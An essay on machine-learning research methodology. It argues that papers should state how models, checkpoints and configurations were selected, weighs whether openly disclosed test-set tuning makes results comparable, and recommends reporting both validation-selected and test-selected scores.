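The sentence about early test scores is probably the hardest to write, and no other part of the paper would reveal the same thing. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026), a paper on training networks to tell matching examples from non-matching ones, shows why it is needed. Its appendix is otherwise clear. The researchers held out 20% of the labelled training examples in each class, chose configurations and checkpoints on those alone, and reported the winners' test performance, with "no test-set tuning". They also note that this procedure is a key change from earlier drafts, which helps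 anyone who has read one. But if those drafts reported results on the same test sets, the researchers had already seen test scores when they adopted the new procedure, and those scores may have influenced the method's design.

Papers that compare robustness should also state which conditions the validation data came from and whether the data had group labels. For defences against adversarial examples, they should name the attack used to choose the checkpoint and the one used to compute the final score. Tables should label any oracle results. For a copied baseline, one more sentence is enough, such as "We took the ERM figure from an earlier paper, which chose its model using group labels."

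By comparison, consider a sentence like this one:

> We report the best result for each method.

"Best" could refer to seeds, checkpoints or configurations, and the researcher could have judged it on validation or test data, after five trials or five hundred. If she used a validation split, an adequate version would be:

> For each method, we trained 30 random configurations, kept the last checkpoint of each, and report the test accuracy of the one with the highest validation accuracy.

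If she chose on the test images, she should write:

> For each method, we report the highest accuracy on the 10,000 test images among 30 random configurations, using the last checkpoint of each run. We had no separate validation split, so these scores are biased upwards.

### Does disclosure make test-tuned results usable?

Fregonara and colleagues consider it reasonable to compare openly test-tuned results with one another, though not with validation-tuned ones, because rankings barely changed in their experiments. In their view, a researcher whose competitors have all published test-tuned scores can tune on the test set too, say so, and compare her results with theirs. They add that they "do not aim to normalize test-tuning", because it biases the scores.

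Accepting test-set tuning when it is disclosed could encourage more of it. Each researcher who does this publishes another test-tuned score that the next one has to match, and if a sentence of disclosure were enough, there would be little reason to set aside a validation split. Disclosures also get lost when later papers copy the scores. ERM results on Waterbirds already circulate in tables with no description of how the models were selected. The evidence that rankings survive test-set tuning comes from random searches with equal budgets, so readers can't tell whether it applies if a disclosure leaves out the number of configurations.

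The alternative to disclosed test-tuning, though, is often undisclosed test-tuning, since textbooks already forbid the practice and people do it regardless. Fregonara and colleagues mention that, on an extreme view, it counts as academic fraud. A researcher who expects that reaction has good reason not to mention it, and her readers will then compare her scores with ones obtained without test-tuning. NeurIPS tells reviewers not to penalise honesty about limitations, which should help if reviewers follow the instruction.

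I find the case for disclosure convincing for old results, because the researchers may be unable to repeat the experiments and a label shows readers which comparisons are safe. The case is weaker for new papers, because a researcher can usually select from the same networks twice, once by validation accuracy and once by test accuracy, as Fregonara and colleagues did, and report both winners' test scores. The test-selected score can be compared with older test-tuned papers, and the validation-selected score is the performance estimate that later researchers should cite.

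Reporting both requires setting aside some training data for validation and scoring every network on the test set, but it requires no extra training runs. The researcher should score the networks on the test set only after settling everything else.
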